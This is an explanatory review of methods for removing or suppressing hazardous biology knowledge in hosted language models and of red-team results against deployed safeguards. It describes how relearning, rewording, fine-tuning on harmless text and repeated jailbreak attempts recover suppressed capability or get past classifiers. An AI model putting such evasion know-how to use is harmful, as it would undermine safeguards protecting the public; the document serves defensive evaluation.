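A deployer can use a method only if the model's API returns what the method requires. The least demanding method is in-context unlearning, which Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which requires only control of the prompt. In the prompt, the deployer includes examples of the unwanted material with wrong answers, followed by other examples with correct answers, and the model imitates the pattern. However, the deployer must keep the sensitive material and send it with every query, so this is a poor way to honour a request to delete somebody's data.

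*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also works entirely through the prompt. Its detector combines a small classifier with a measure of similarity to stored hazardous questions. If the detector flags a question, a second model writes step-by-step reasoning about why to refuse, and the software attaches this reasoning and a safety policy to the question before the hosted model answers. Unlike CBD, DRAGON relies on the hosted model to follow the added text.

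DRAGON brought WMDP biology accuracy close to chance on nine open models. On Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 28.4%, with no loss on MMLU. In-context unlearning did much worse on Zephyr-7B, where accuracy fell only from 64.3% to 51.1%, even though Wang and colleagues applied it to exactly the right questions. Editing the weights was not reliably better. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU reduced biology accuracy only from 73.1% to 66.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy by eight points.

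DRAGON's unchanged MMLU scores overstate how well it preserves performance on harmless questions, because Wang and colleagues used MMLU questions as the harmless examples when they trained the classifier. The detector wrongly flagged 0.79% of MMLU questions, but 11% of a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 5% of a sample of general instructions.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of what a user would read. Wang and colleagues checked which of the four answer letters the model rated most likely, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture realistic use. Their software classed only 17% of Yi-34B's written replies to the biology questions as refusals, although accuracy had fallen to 31.5%. The other 83% were not necessarily harmful, but the multiple-choice score can't be used to tell whether they were.

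In the DRAGON paper's tests, a well-known role-play jailbreak called AIM succeeded 76% of the time against the unprotected Zephyr model, 71% against the RMU version and 17% against DRAGON. DRAGON's detector also caught at least 95% of WMDP questions that had been paraphrased, cut down to keywords or misspelled. However, none of these attacks changed in response to DRAGON's replies.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, need more from the provider. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. Their method fine-tunes one of two identical small models to forget the material and transfers the resulting change to the large one:

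new logits = large model's logits + α × (tuned small model's logits − original small model's logits).

The constant α controls the strength. In one TOFU example, the correct answer was that the author Hina Ameen writes about geology. At α = 0.2 the system still gave that answer, at α = 1 it fluently answered mythology instead, and at α = 5 it produced gibberish.

Huang and colleagues adjusted offset unlearning and direct fine-tuning until both matched the retrained model on the forget questions. When both used gradient ascent, offset unlearning kept more knowledge of real authors than direct fine-tuning did (75.0 against 52.3), but less about the invented authors it was supposed to remember (41.0 against 51.2). Offset unlearning did much worse in Xie and colleagues' WMDP test, where accuracy fell only from 50.95% to 50.63%.

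Huang and colleagues call offset unlearning suitable for black-box models because it doesn't require access to the large model's weights. It does require the model's logits, which an API that returns only finished text doesn't supply, and they note that providers have begun to restrict access to logits. The tutoring company could use CBD or DRAGON today, but offset unlearning only if its provider exposed the logits.

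| Method | What it needs | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt (Thaker and colleagues) | Control of the prompt | 63.7% → 48.7% | 58.1% → 46.1% |
| Prompted input filter (Thaker and colleagues) | Control of what reaches the model | 63.7% → 47.5% | 58.1% → 56.6% |
| CBD (Xie and colleagues) | Finished replies, plus two small models of the deployer's own | 65.3% → 25.8% | 59.0% → 52.7% |
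| DRAGON on Zephyr-7B (Wang and colleagues) | Control of the prompt, plus a detector and a second model | 64.3% → 25.3% | 59.0% → 58.9% |
| Offset unlearning, as tested by Xie and colleagues | The large model's logits | 65.3% → 65.7% | 59.0% → 58.2% |
| RMU, as reported by Thaker and colleagues | The weights | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |

The set-ups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the table shows that a deployer can get a low score without access to the weights.

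### Whether controlling the outputs is enough

Defenders of guardrails, such as Thaker and colleagues, argue that only a model's outputs matter when people use it through an API. They add that unlearning private data makes little sense in any other setting, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. They also point to failures of fine-tuning. Other researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten material from fine-tuned models, and in their own tests fine-tuned models were more likely to invent an answer where a guardrail would refuse.

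Feng and colleagues support part of this case. They count prompts, retrieval changes and adjustments to token choice as legitimate unlearning methods, alongside weight editing, and judge all of them by the model's outputs. They argue that having weights similar to a retrained model's is neither necessary nor sufficient for suppressing unwanted content.

The objection is that benchmark scores cannot distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that still stores it but doesn't output it. Kaleem (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* by teaching GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of 108 invented people, which let him control which of these facts a model had learned. For each model, he trained a comparison version that never learned 48 of the facts. He also made the fully taught version stop giving those 48 answers while keeping its lower layers frozen, which guaranteed that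 the facts remained there.

Kaleem then measured how well tests could separate the hidden facts from the never-taught ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tests that questioned the models, with either the training wording or paraphrases, scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Tests that used the models' internals scored between 0.65 and 1.00. The models were very small and the facts were single words, but the failure of questioning doesn't seem peculiar to small models, because two systems that answer the same questions equally badly will get the same score.

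Models that suppressed a person's true birthplace gave that city a much lower probability than models that were never taught it. A model without that knowledge would have no basis for ranking the true city below the alternatives, so the low probability is a sign that the knowledge remains. Checking for this doesn't require the weights, but it does require token probabilities and a matching model that never learned the facts, which a deployer is unlikely to have for a hosted model.

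Kaleem's experiment doesn't refute the defenders by their own standard. If a pupil asks only the kinds of question in the test and the tutor reveals nothing, what the model stores makes no difference to that pupil. The disagreement is about questions outside the test. The benchmark score is the same whether a fact is lost or hidden, but only a hidden fact might come out when the question is reworded.

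The same doubt applies to the fine-tuned models in these comparisons. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most gradient-based unlearning in its weakest category, behavioural suppression. According to the survey, methods in this category should hold only under standard conditions and against people without access to the weights. A filter that matches a fine-tuned model on WMDP may therefore only have matched another way of hiding the answers.

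## Whether changing the weights removes the capability

In the benchmark comparisons, edited models were the standard that prompts and filters had to match. Researchers test how much an edited model has lost by training it a little more. If the edit only suppressed facts that the weights still hold, a short round of training should bring them back, but if the facts are gone, the model has to learn them again.

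### Getting facts back after unlearning

Retraining a model on material it was made to unlearn shows little about whether the material was still in the weights, because retraining teaches it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which twentieth-century events happened. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. If the model could answer those 157 again, the answers must still have been in the weights.

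They tried three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained material, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model trains on general text, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. This rate somewhat overstates recovery, since guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, pure guessing would count as 42% recovery, which is still far below 88%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

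The result was different for facts learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then made it unlearn them. The first version of the dataset gave some people two birthdays, and the facts seemed to come back after retraining. With the corrected dataset, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never been taught the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was little sign that the facts remained after unlearning with those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which are easy to reverse.

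That is only one dataset, but it casts doubt on TOFU results, because models also learn TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. A method that succeeds on TOFU may have removed knowledge that was easier to remove. The model behind the biology tutor probably acquired most of its knowledge of pathogens in pretraining.

Retraining can miss facts that are still present, for instance if each one is hidden in a different part of the model. But when Deeb and Roger built a model to hide birthdays while keeping them in frozen layers, much as Kaleem did with birthplaces, retraining raised accuracy on the hidden facts from 35% to 83%. The test doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide programming into two halves so that training on one doesn't help with the other. The same is probably true of much laboratory biology.

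#### Attacks that need less

An attacker may be able to restore a suppressed capability without training on any of the forbidden material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Hu and colleagues, who recovered suppressed information by fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection.

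Rewording a question can sometimes recover information that a model was trained to forget. Deeb and Roger describe earlier work in which Lynch and colleagues extracted information about Harry Potter from a model that had supposedly forgotten it, using several methods that included changing the format of the questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that some questions requiring several steps of reasoning leak considerably more than direct ones. Such a question might ask which river runs through an author's birthplace instead of where the author was born. Pupils using the tutor can ask questions like this even though they can't retrain the model.

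Newer unlearning methods resist retraining somewhat better. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods are vulnerable because they mostly alter the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor directions last longer, and retraining recovered significantly less of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material after unlearning with a method built on this finding.

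A provider can't choose a durable method by its benchmark score, though. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before a relearning attack allowed the most capability to return after it, on three models. Recovery figures can also make a method look less durable than it is. Gradient ascent had damaged one of these models, Zephyr-7B, so badly that its general accuracy was 26%, and the attack raised that to 55%. Some of the hazardous answers probably came back because the attack had repaired the model as a whole.

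### Leaving the material out of training

A model that never trained on the material has no hidden knowledge of it. If a model has already trained on the material, the provider can retrain it from scratch without it. The provider can also filter the material out before the first training run, but then has to decide what to leave out before any customer asks.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of several models with 6.9 billion weights. They first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the looser version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put some of them back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and they saw no loss of ability outside biology.

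The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The models still substantially resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had undone circuit breaking, but it did not restore any of the capability in the filtered models.

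In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack of 10,000 training steps takes about ten hours on a high-end chip and costs around $50. They treat that many steps as enough to undo the filtering, although O'Brien and colleagues report that their models were still resistant at that point. The right papers may be harder to get than the computing power. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

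Filtering gives much less protection when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues left all viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

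#### Finer filters and active suppression

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the token-filtered model's medical performance to normal as to restore that of a model unlearned with RMU.

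Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used the discarded documents to train against the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion weights, the counts were:

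| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Attackers needed twenty times as much training to recover a capability suppressed during training as to recover one removed by filtering alone. But Glarou and Jaggi trained these models on about 20 billion tokens, or about 20 per weight, and the attacker still needed only about a ten-thousandth of that data.

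These counts are tiny compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, probably in part because the two groups measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to expert questions. The other group measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which depends partly on the paper's style, and a model can pick up style quickly.

A filtered model trained on 300 million tokens of virology papers learns virology from those papers. This matters to anyone worried about what an attacker could do with the model, but it isn't evidence that the filtering failed to keep the subject out.

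### What a provider could do for one customer

If the tutoring company asked its provider for a version of the model without advanced virology, the provider could filter the training data and train a new model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that doing this for every customer would be prohibitively expensive. Applying unlearning to a copy of the existing model would be much cheaper, but the copy would still need its own hosting, and the virology would probably still be in its weights.

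The provider could also train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned copy, hoping that only the visible behaviour carries over. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this with small models made to unlearn a language or arithmetic. Rathi and Radford report that the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. But the new model takes as many training steps as the original did, so doing this with a large hosted model for one customer isn't realistic.

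Roland and colleagues designed a model with parts that the provider can switch off. At each layer they add small modules beside the main network, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …,

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, a virology paper always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the core. Most of what is specific to virology therefore collects in the module.

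The test used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off worked about as well as training a separate model on data with that subject filtered out, and it resisted fine-tuning much better than ordinary unlearning did. Each module can be switched on or off separately, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. The method also worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject label. The filtered model was then as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model.

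Shilov and colleagues got similar results with a smaller model trained on Wikipedia. They confined knowledge of biology to a few dedicated weights and set them to zero. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU. The provider can keep a copy from before the deletion, so one training run produces a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else.

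This would be close to ideal for the tutoring company, because its provider could leave virology on for a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for schools. But the provider would have to build the modules in from the start, and Roland and colleagues tested nothing larger than 5 billion weights. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous subject overlaps with a wanted one.

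### Changing the weights through a fine-tuning API

Some providers let customers change a model's weights in a limited way. The customer uploads example questions and answers, the provider fine-tunes a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy without seeing its weights.

The tutoring company could upload hazardous questions paired with refusals or wrong answers. Deeb and Roger tested training on wrong answers and found that it lowered accuracy less than the other two methods they tested, gradient ascent and RMU. For facts from pretraining, retraining restored the accuracy. An API that accepts only example answers doesn't support the other two methods, because gradient ascent requires running the training in reverse and RMU requires access to the model's internal states. The company would therefore change the weights but only suppress the capability.

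Fine-tuning could also weaken the provider's protections. The company might upload thousands of harmless lessons to give the tutor a friendlier style. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, training on harmless text was enough to undo circuit breaking. They had full control of a fairly small model, so a hosted one might behave differently. Even so, a company that fine-tunes its tutor shouldn't assume that the provider's safety results still apply.

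A deployer could use the same API to test whether the capability was removed. Deeb and Roger's retraining uses ordinary multiple-choice questions and answers, which the deployer could upload if the provider allowed the subject. If accuracy then rose on facts that weren't in the upload, the model must still have contained them. If it didn't rise, the deployer would have some evidence of removal, but not proof.

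### Supplying what the model lacks

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal wouldn't end the need for filters, because language models can learn from their prompts and a user can put the missing knowledge back. In their example, a model whose knowledge of tigers has been removed still has the concepts of cats, stripes and large size, which it needs for other animals. If a user describes a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the concept of stripes would prevent this, but it would also make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

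Their more serious example is a model that was never trained on the word "bomb". If it has learned enough chemistry, a user can describe a substance with certain properties under another name and ask how to make it. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this, because the retrained model will have learned the same chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a provider has to filter content whatever it does to the weights.

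They report no experiments, but others have since found evidence for both halves of the argument. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles so that they could switch off what it had learned from any one of them. For comparison, they also retrained the model without the article. The retrained model still correctly predicted some facts that appeared only in that article, apparently by inferring them from the rest of Wikipedia.

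O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. They wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a research paper. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer on their own but did well when the prompt included the right abstract. Circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract in the prompt, so combining it with filtering worked whether or not the abstract was supplied. But nothing they tried worked against an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the abstract.

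#### How far this goes for skills

The questions in that test were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. Answering them tests reading comprehension and doesn't show that a model could learn a difficult laboratory skill from its prompt. Shumailov and colleagues themselves note that some tasks can't be solved perfectly from a description.

One of the protein models' tasks is to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, an ability that would be hard to put into words. Filtering viruses out of the training data made the largest model noticeably worse at this for viral proteins. Training on a large number of sequences restored the ability, but there is no obvious paragraph that would have done the same.

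Rathi and Radford's filtered models also failed at more than recall. When asked everyday health questions, they used medical words but almost always used them wrongly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A glossary in the prompt might have corrected that mistake without making the model any good at diagnosis. But these models were very small. Current hosted models reason far better and can process whole books, so a small model's failure to learn something from its prompt is only weak evidence that they would fail too.

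A user who has to supply the knowledge also gains less from the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous papers, a person can use it without a language model. This objection is fair when the user lacks a fact, but weaker when the user has the paper and can't understand it, because the model could still help by explaining it.

The argument is therefore strongest for facts and for conclusions that follow from ordinary knowledge, and weaker for abilities that take a lot of practice. Hazardous biology involves both. A model without virology knowledge would probably be less useful to someone trying to cause harm, but the tutoring company would still need to check what pupils paste into it.

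### Behind the API and with the weights

Most of the recovery experiments require an attacker who can train the model. A pupil can only send text, so the finding that 50 steps of fine-tuning undo RMU has little direct bearing on the tutor. Against a pupil, the main benefit of removal is that a jailbreak that gets past every filter reaches a model with less to reveal. The same would be true against someone who stole the company's API key and bypassed its filters.

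The evidence on how well weight changes resist hostile prompts is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt attack. Filtering the training data worked better on average than circuit breaking against strings of text that an algorithm had optimised to draw out the answers, but circuit breaking worked better against prompts containing 16 example questions with answers. Models with both protections resisted the example questions well.

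Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without the deployer's or provider's prompts and filters. Only changes to the weights still limit what the model can do, and their effectiveness depends heavily on the method. Such a person may be able to undo ordinary unlearning with a few minutes of training. If the relevant material was filtered out of the training data, they have to find it and pay for a longer training run, which is a real obstacle for an amateur but a small one for a well-funded group.

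The tutoring company can't choose between these methods, and it may not be able to find out which one its provider used. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

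## Attack tests on deployed models and their filters

Attack tests, which the industry calls red-teaming, measure how often someone who can only send text gets past a model's safeguards. People or programs try to get forbidden answers, and researchers count the successes. In published results, attacks range from succeeding almost every time to succeeding only a handful of times in hundreds of thousands of attempts, partly because the tests count different things.

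### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on a large set of example conversations, which a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with.

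*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four designs, all built at Anthropic. The oldest had two separate classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered, and the other checked the reply without the request. The second could miss replies that are recognisably harmful only next to the question, such as single-letter answers to WMDP.

The second design judges requests and replies together. Its classifier checks the request first, then rechecks the conversation every few tokens as the reply is generated, and can stop the reply partway through. It took about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to check the replies.

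The third design added a first stage, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one that determines whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the first classifier can be small and flag exchanges on weak evidence. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the system's computing use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the second design.

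The final design, which Anthropic ran on live traffic until January 2026, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = sigmoid(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b),

where each a is an activation, training sets the values of b and each w, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training uses the average score over 16 tokens in a row, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a whole conversation.

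The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange as well. The final score is then

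0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A probe and a text classifier work well together because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the pair let fewer attacks through than two text classifiers did. The scores of the two text classifiers tended to rise and fall together, so the second added little to the first.

### What the testers found

Anthropic offered bounties to people who could find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted as a serious failure of the safeguards if a method got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as the answer a model without safeguards would give. A full universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

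| Design | Serious failures | Queries by testers | Full universal jailbreaks in the bounty tests | Running cost (oldest = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first stage added | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe as first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

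Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find. The zero for the third design applies only to the bounty tests. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues published an automated attack that had defeated deployed classifiers.

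The counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. At the oldest design's failure rate, testers would have found about four serious failures in either 226,000 or 198,000 queries. If failures turn up at random, testers would still find two or fewer in the first case about 21% of the time at that same rate, and one or none in the second about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between the second and third tests. The clearest gain is in cost, which fell more than 40-fold between the second design and the last.

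One failure in 198,000 queries doesn't measure the chance that a given question gets through, because most of those queries were unsuccessful draft attacks. A successful method works on most of the forbidden questions, and anyone who learns of it can reuse it.

A simple count of jailbreaks also gives equal weight to a crude trick that anyone can copy and one that takes an expert a week. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has proposed a severity scale instead. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already grade software flaws.

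Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate by having it score a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. It would have refused about one request in 2,000 (0.05%), compared with 0.38% for the first published version of the classifiers. A biology class should expect a higher rate, because nearly all requests to the tutor are about biology, while most requests to Claude are not. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

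### The price of a jailbreak

Anthropic's figures describe one company's safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared four companies' models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They built 1,500 attacks by combining techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

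The attacks covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each attack was first tested on eight questions per subject. Those that worked on at least half went on to a set of 24, and those that passed that round went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one subject.

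| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker without it would spend. Experience also matters, as more than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one subject, compared with 6% of the random attacks.

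The $58 is probably not what it costs to get hazardous biology information. The expert-chosen attacks had found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. That result is less reassuring than it looks, because human checks found that the automatic grader had missed about a third of the successful biology attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology questions would be credited with 48 successes, below the 54 needed to count as universal.

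The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also limited evidence. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the usual 95% confidence level still allows up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations to work, or as many as 300,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say cost more but can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

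Still, the gap between the two pairs of models is too large for chance or grading errors to explain. The tutoring company can't build safeguards like those on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol into another company's model, but it can choose which model to buy, and that choice is likely to make more difference than any filter it adds. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weaker built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked without changes.

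#### A test by government auditors

A model that does well in tests against universal jailbreaks can still help an attacker. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each model produced a viable attack plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques.

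GAO and FAR.AI had very different standards for a successful attack. GAO's staff needed one workable plan, could adjust their approach as they went, and had hours to work. A FAR.AI attack had to work unchanged on 54 of 72 questions. GAO also tested earlier versions of the models, and its plans involved explosives and attacks on the electrical grid, so its results give little indication of how well the biology safeguards would have worked. The information in the plans was not new, though GAO found that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

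A school district would probably care more about GAO's kind of failure. A pupil obtaining one dangerous answer would concern the district even if the same method didn't work on the other questions.

### How small rates add up

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures something closer to this and is more recent than FAR.AI's comparison. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon. In the November 2026 reports, that chance was 1.4% in chemistry and 2.9% in biology for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

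These rates look small, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Model and subject | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemistry | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biology | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

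A patient pupil could make 50 attempts in an afternoon. On these assumptions, even the 1.4% rate gives that pupil a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and some of the reasons make the true chance of success lower than the table shows. Attackers differ in ability, and someone who has failed 40 times is probably not very skilled. Suppose half of all attackers have no chance and the other half succeed on 2.8% of attempts. The average is still 1.4%, but only 38% of attackers would succeed within 50 attempts instead of 51%. Repeating nearly the same request also adds little if the safeguards have already caught it.

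Results in Gray Swan's public competitions varied widely between testers. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 testers had any success, and they averaged about 133 successes each. The other three-quarters had none, although some of them may have given up after a few messages. The average success rate therefore doesn't describe either group well.

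Other factors raise the chance. An attacker can learn from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. The first success matters most because the same approach may then work on other questions, and the attacker can pass it to friends who would never have found it themselves. In a school, one capable pupil could share a working approach in a group chat, and the others could use it whatever their skill.

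Attack tests also estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds, the number missing from Amer and colleagues' formula for expected loss. If one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker who makes a single attempt with a 2.9% chance of success, the tutor gives a forbidden reply about once in 345,000 conversations. A large tutoring service might handle that many in a week. But the estimate is based on Gray Swan's attacks, which are probably better than a typical pupil's, and it ignores the tutor's own filters.

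### Refusals by the API and by the model

When a hosted model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a classifier the provider runs around the model. The difference matters to a deployer, who may get one without the other. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 that separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

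The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Part of the test checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests under common attack techniques.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own APIs and runs open models itself, without any classifiers, so only the closed models' scores include the effect of filters. This is a sensible way to represent what a determined user would face. But the tutoring company might use the same closed model through another company's cloud, where the filters can differ and the published score might not apply.

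The access path seems to matter most in biology. *RefusalBench* sent identical biological research prompts to 19 models in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API, with a range of roughly 6 to 78 after allowing for similarities between responses from the same model. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code. *RefusalBench* attributes the difference more to the access path than to the weights.

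Much of the tutoring company's protection may therefore come from the provider's API rather than from the model. A company that changes its cloud supplier should repeat its attack tests even if the model's name stays the same.

### What a deployer can build for itself

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists the main automatic ways of detecting misuse: content filters, language models prompted to act as judges, specially trained classifiers, and linear probes. A deployer can put any of the first three around a hosted model but can't add a probe, because a probe needs the model's activations and the API returns only text.

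Going without a probe weakens protection less than one might expect. Anthropic's first three designs read only text, so a deployer could in principle copy them, including the one that judges requests and replies together. The bounty tests don't clearly show that the probe improved on the best of them. At the third design's failure rate, testers would have found at most one serious failure in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. The evidence that a probe helps comes mainly from the recorded attacks, where adding one to a text classifier improved detection.

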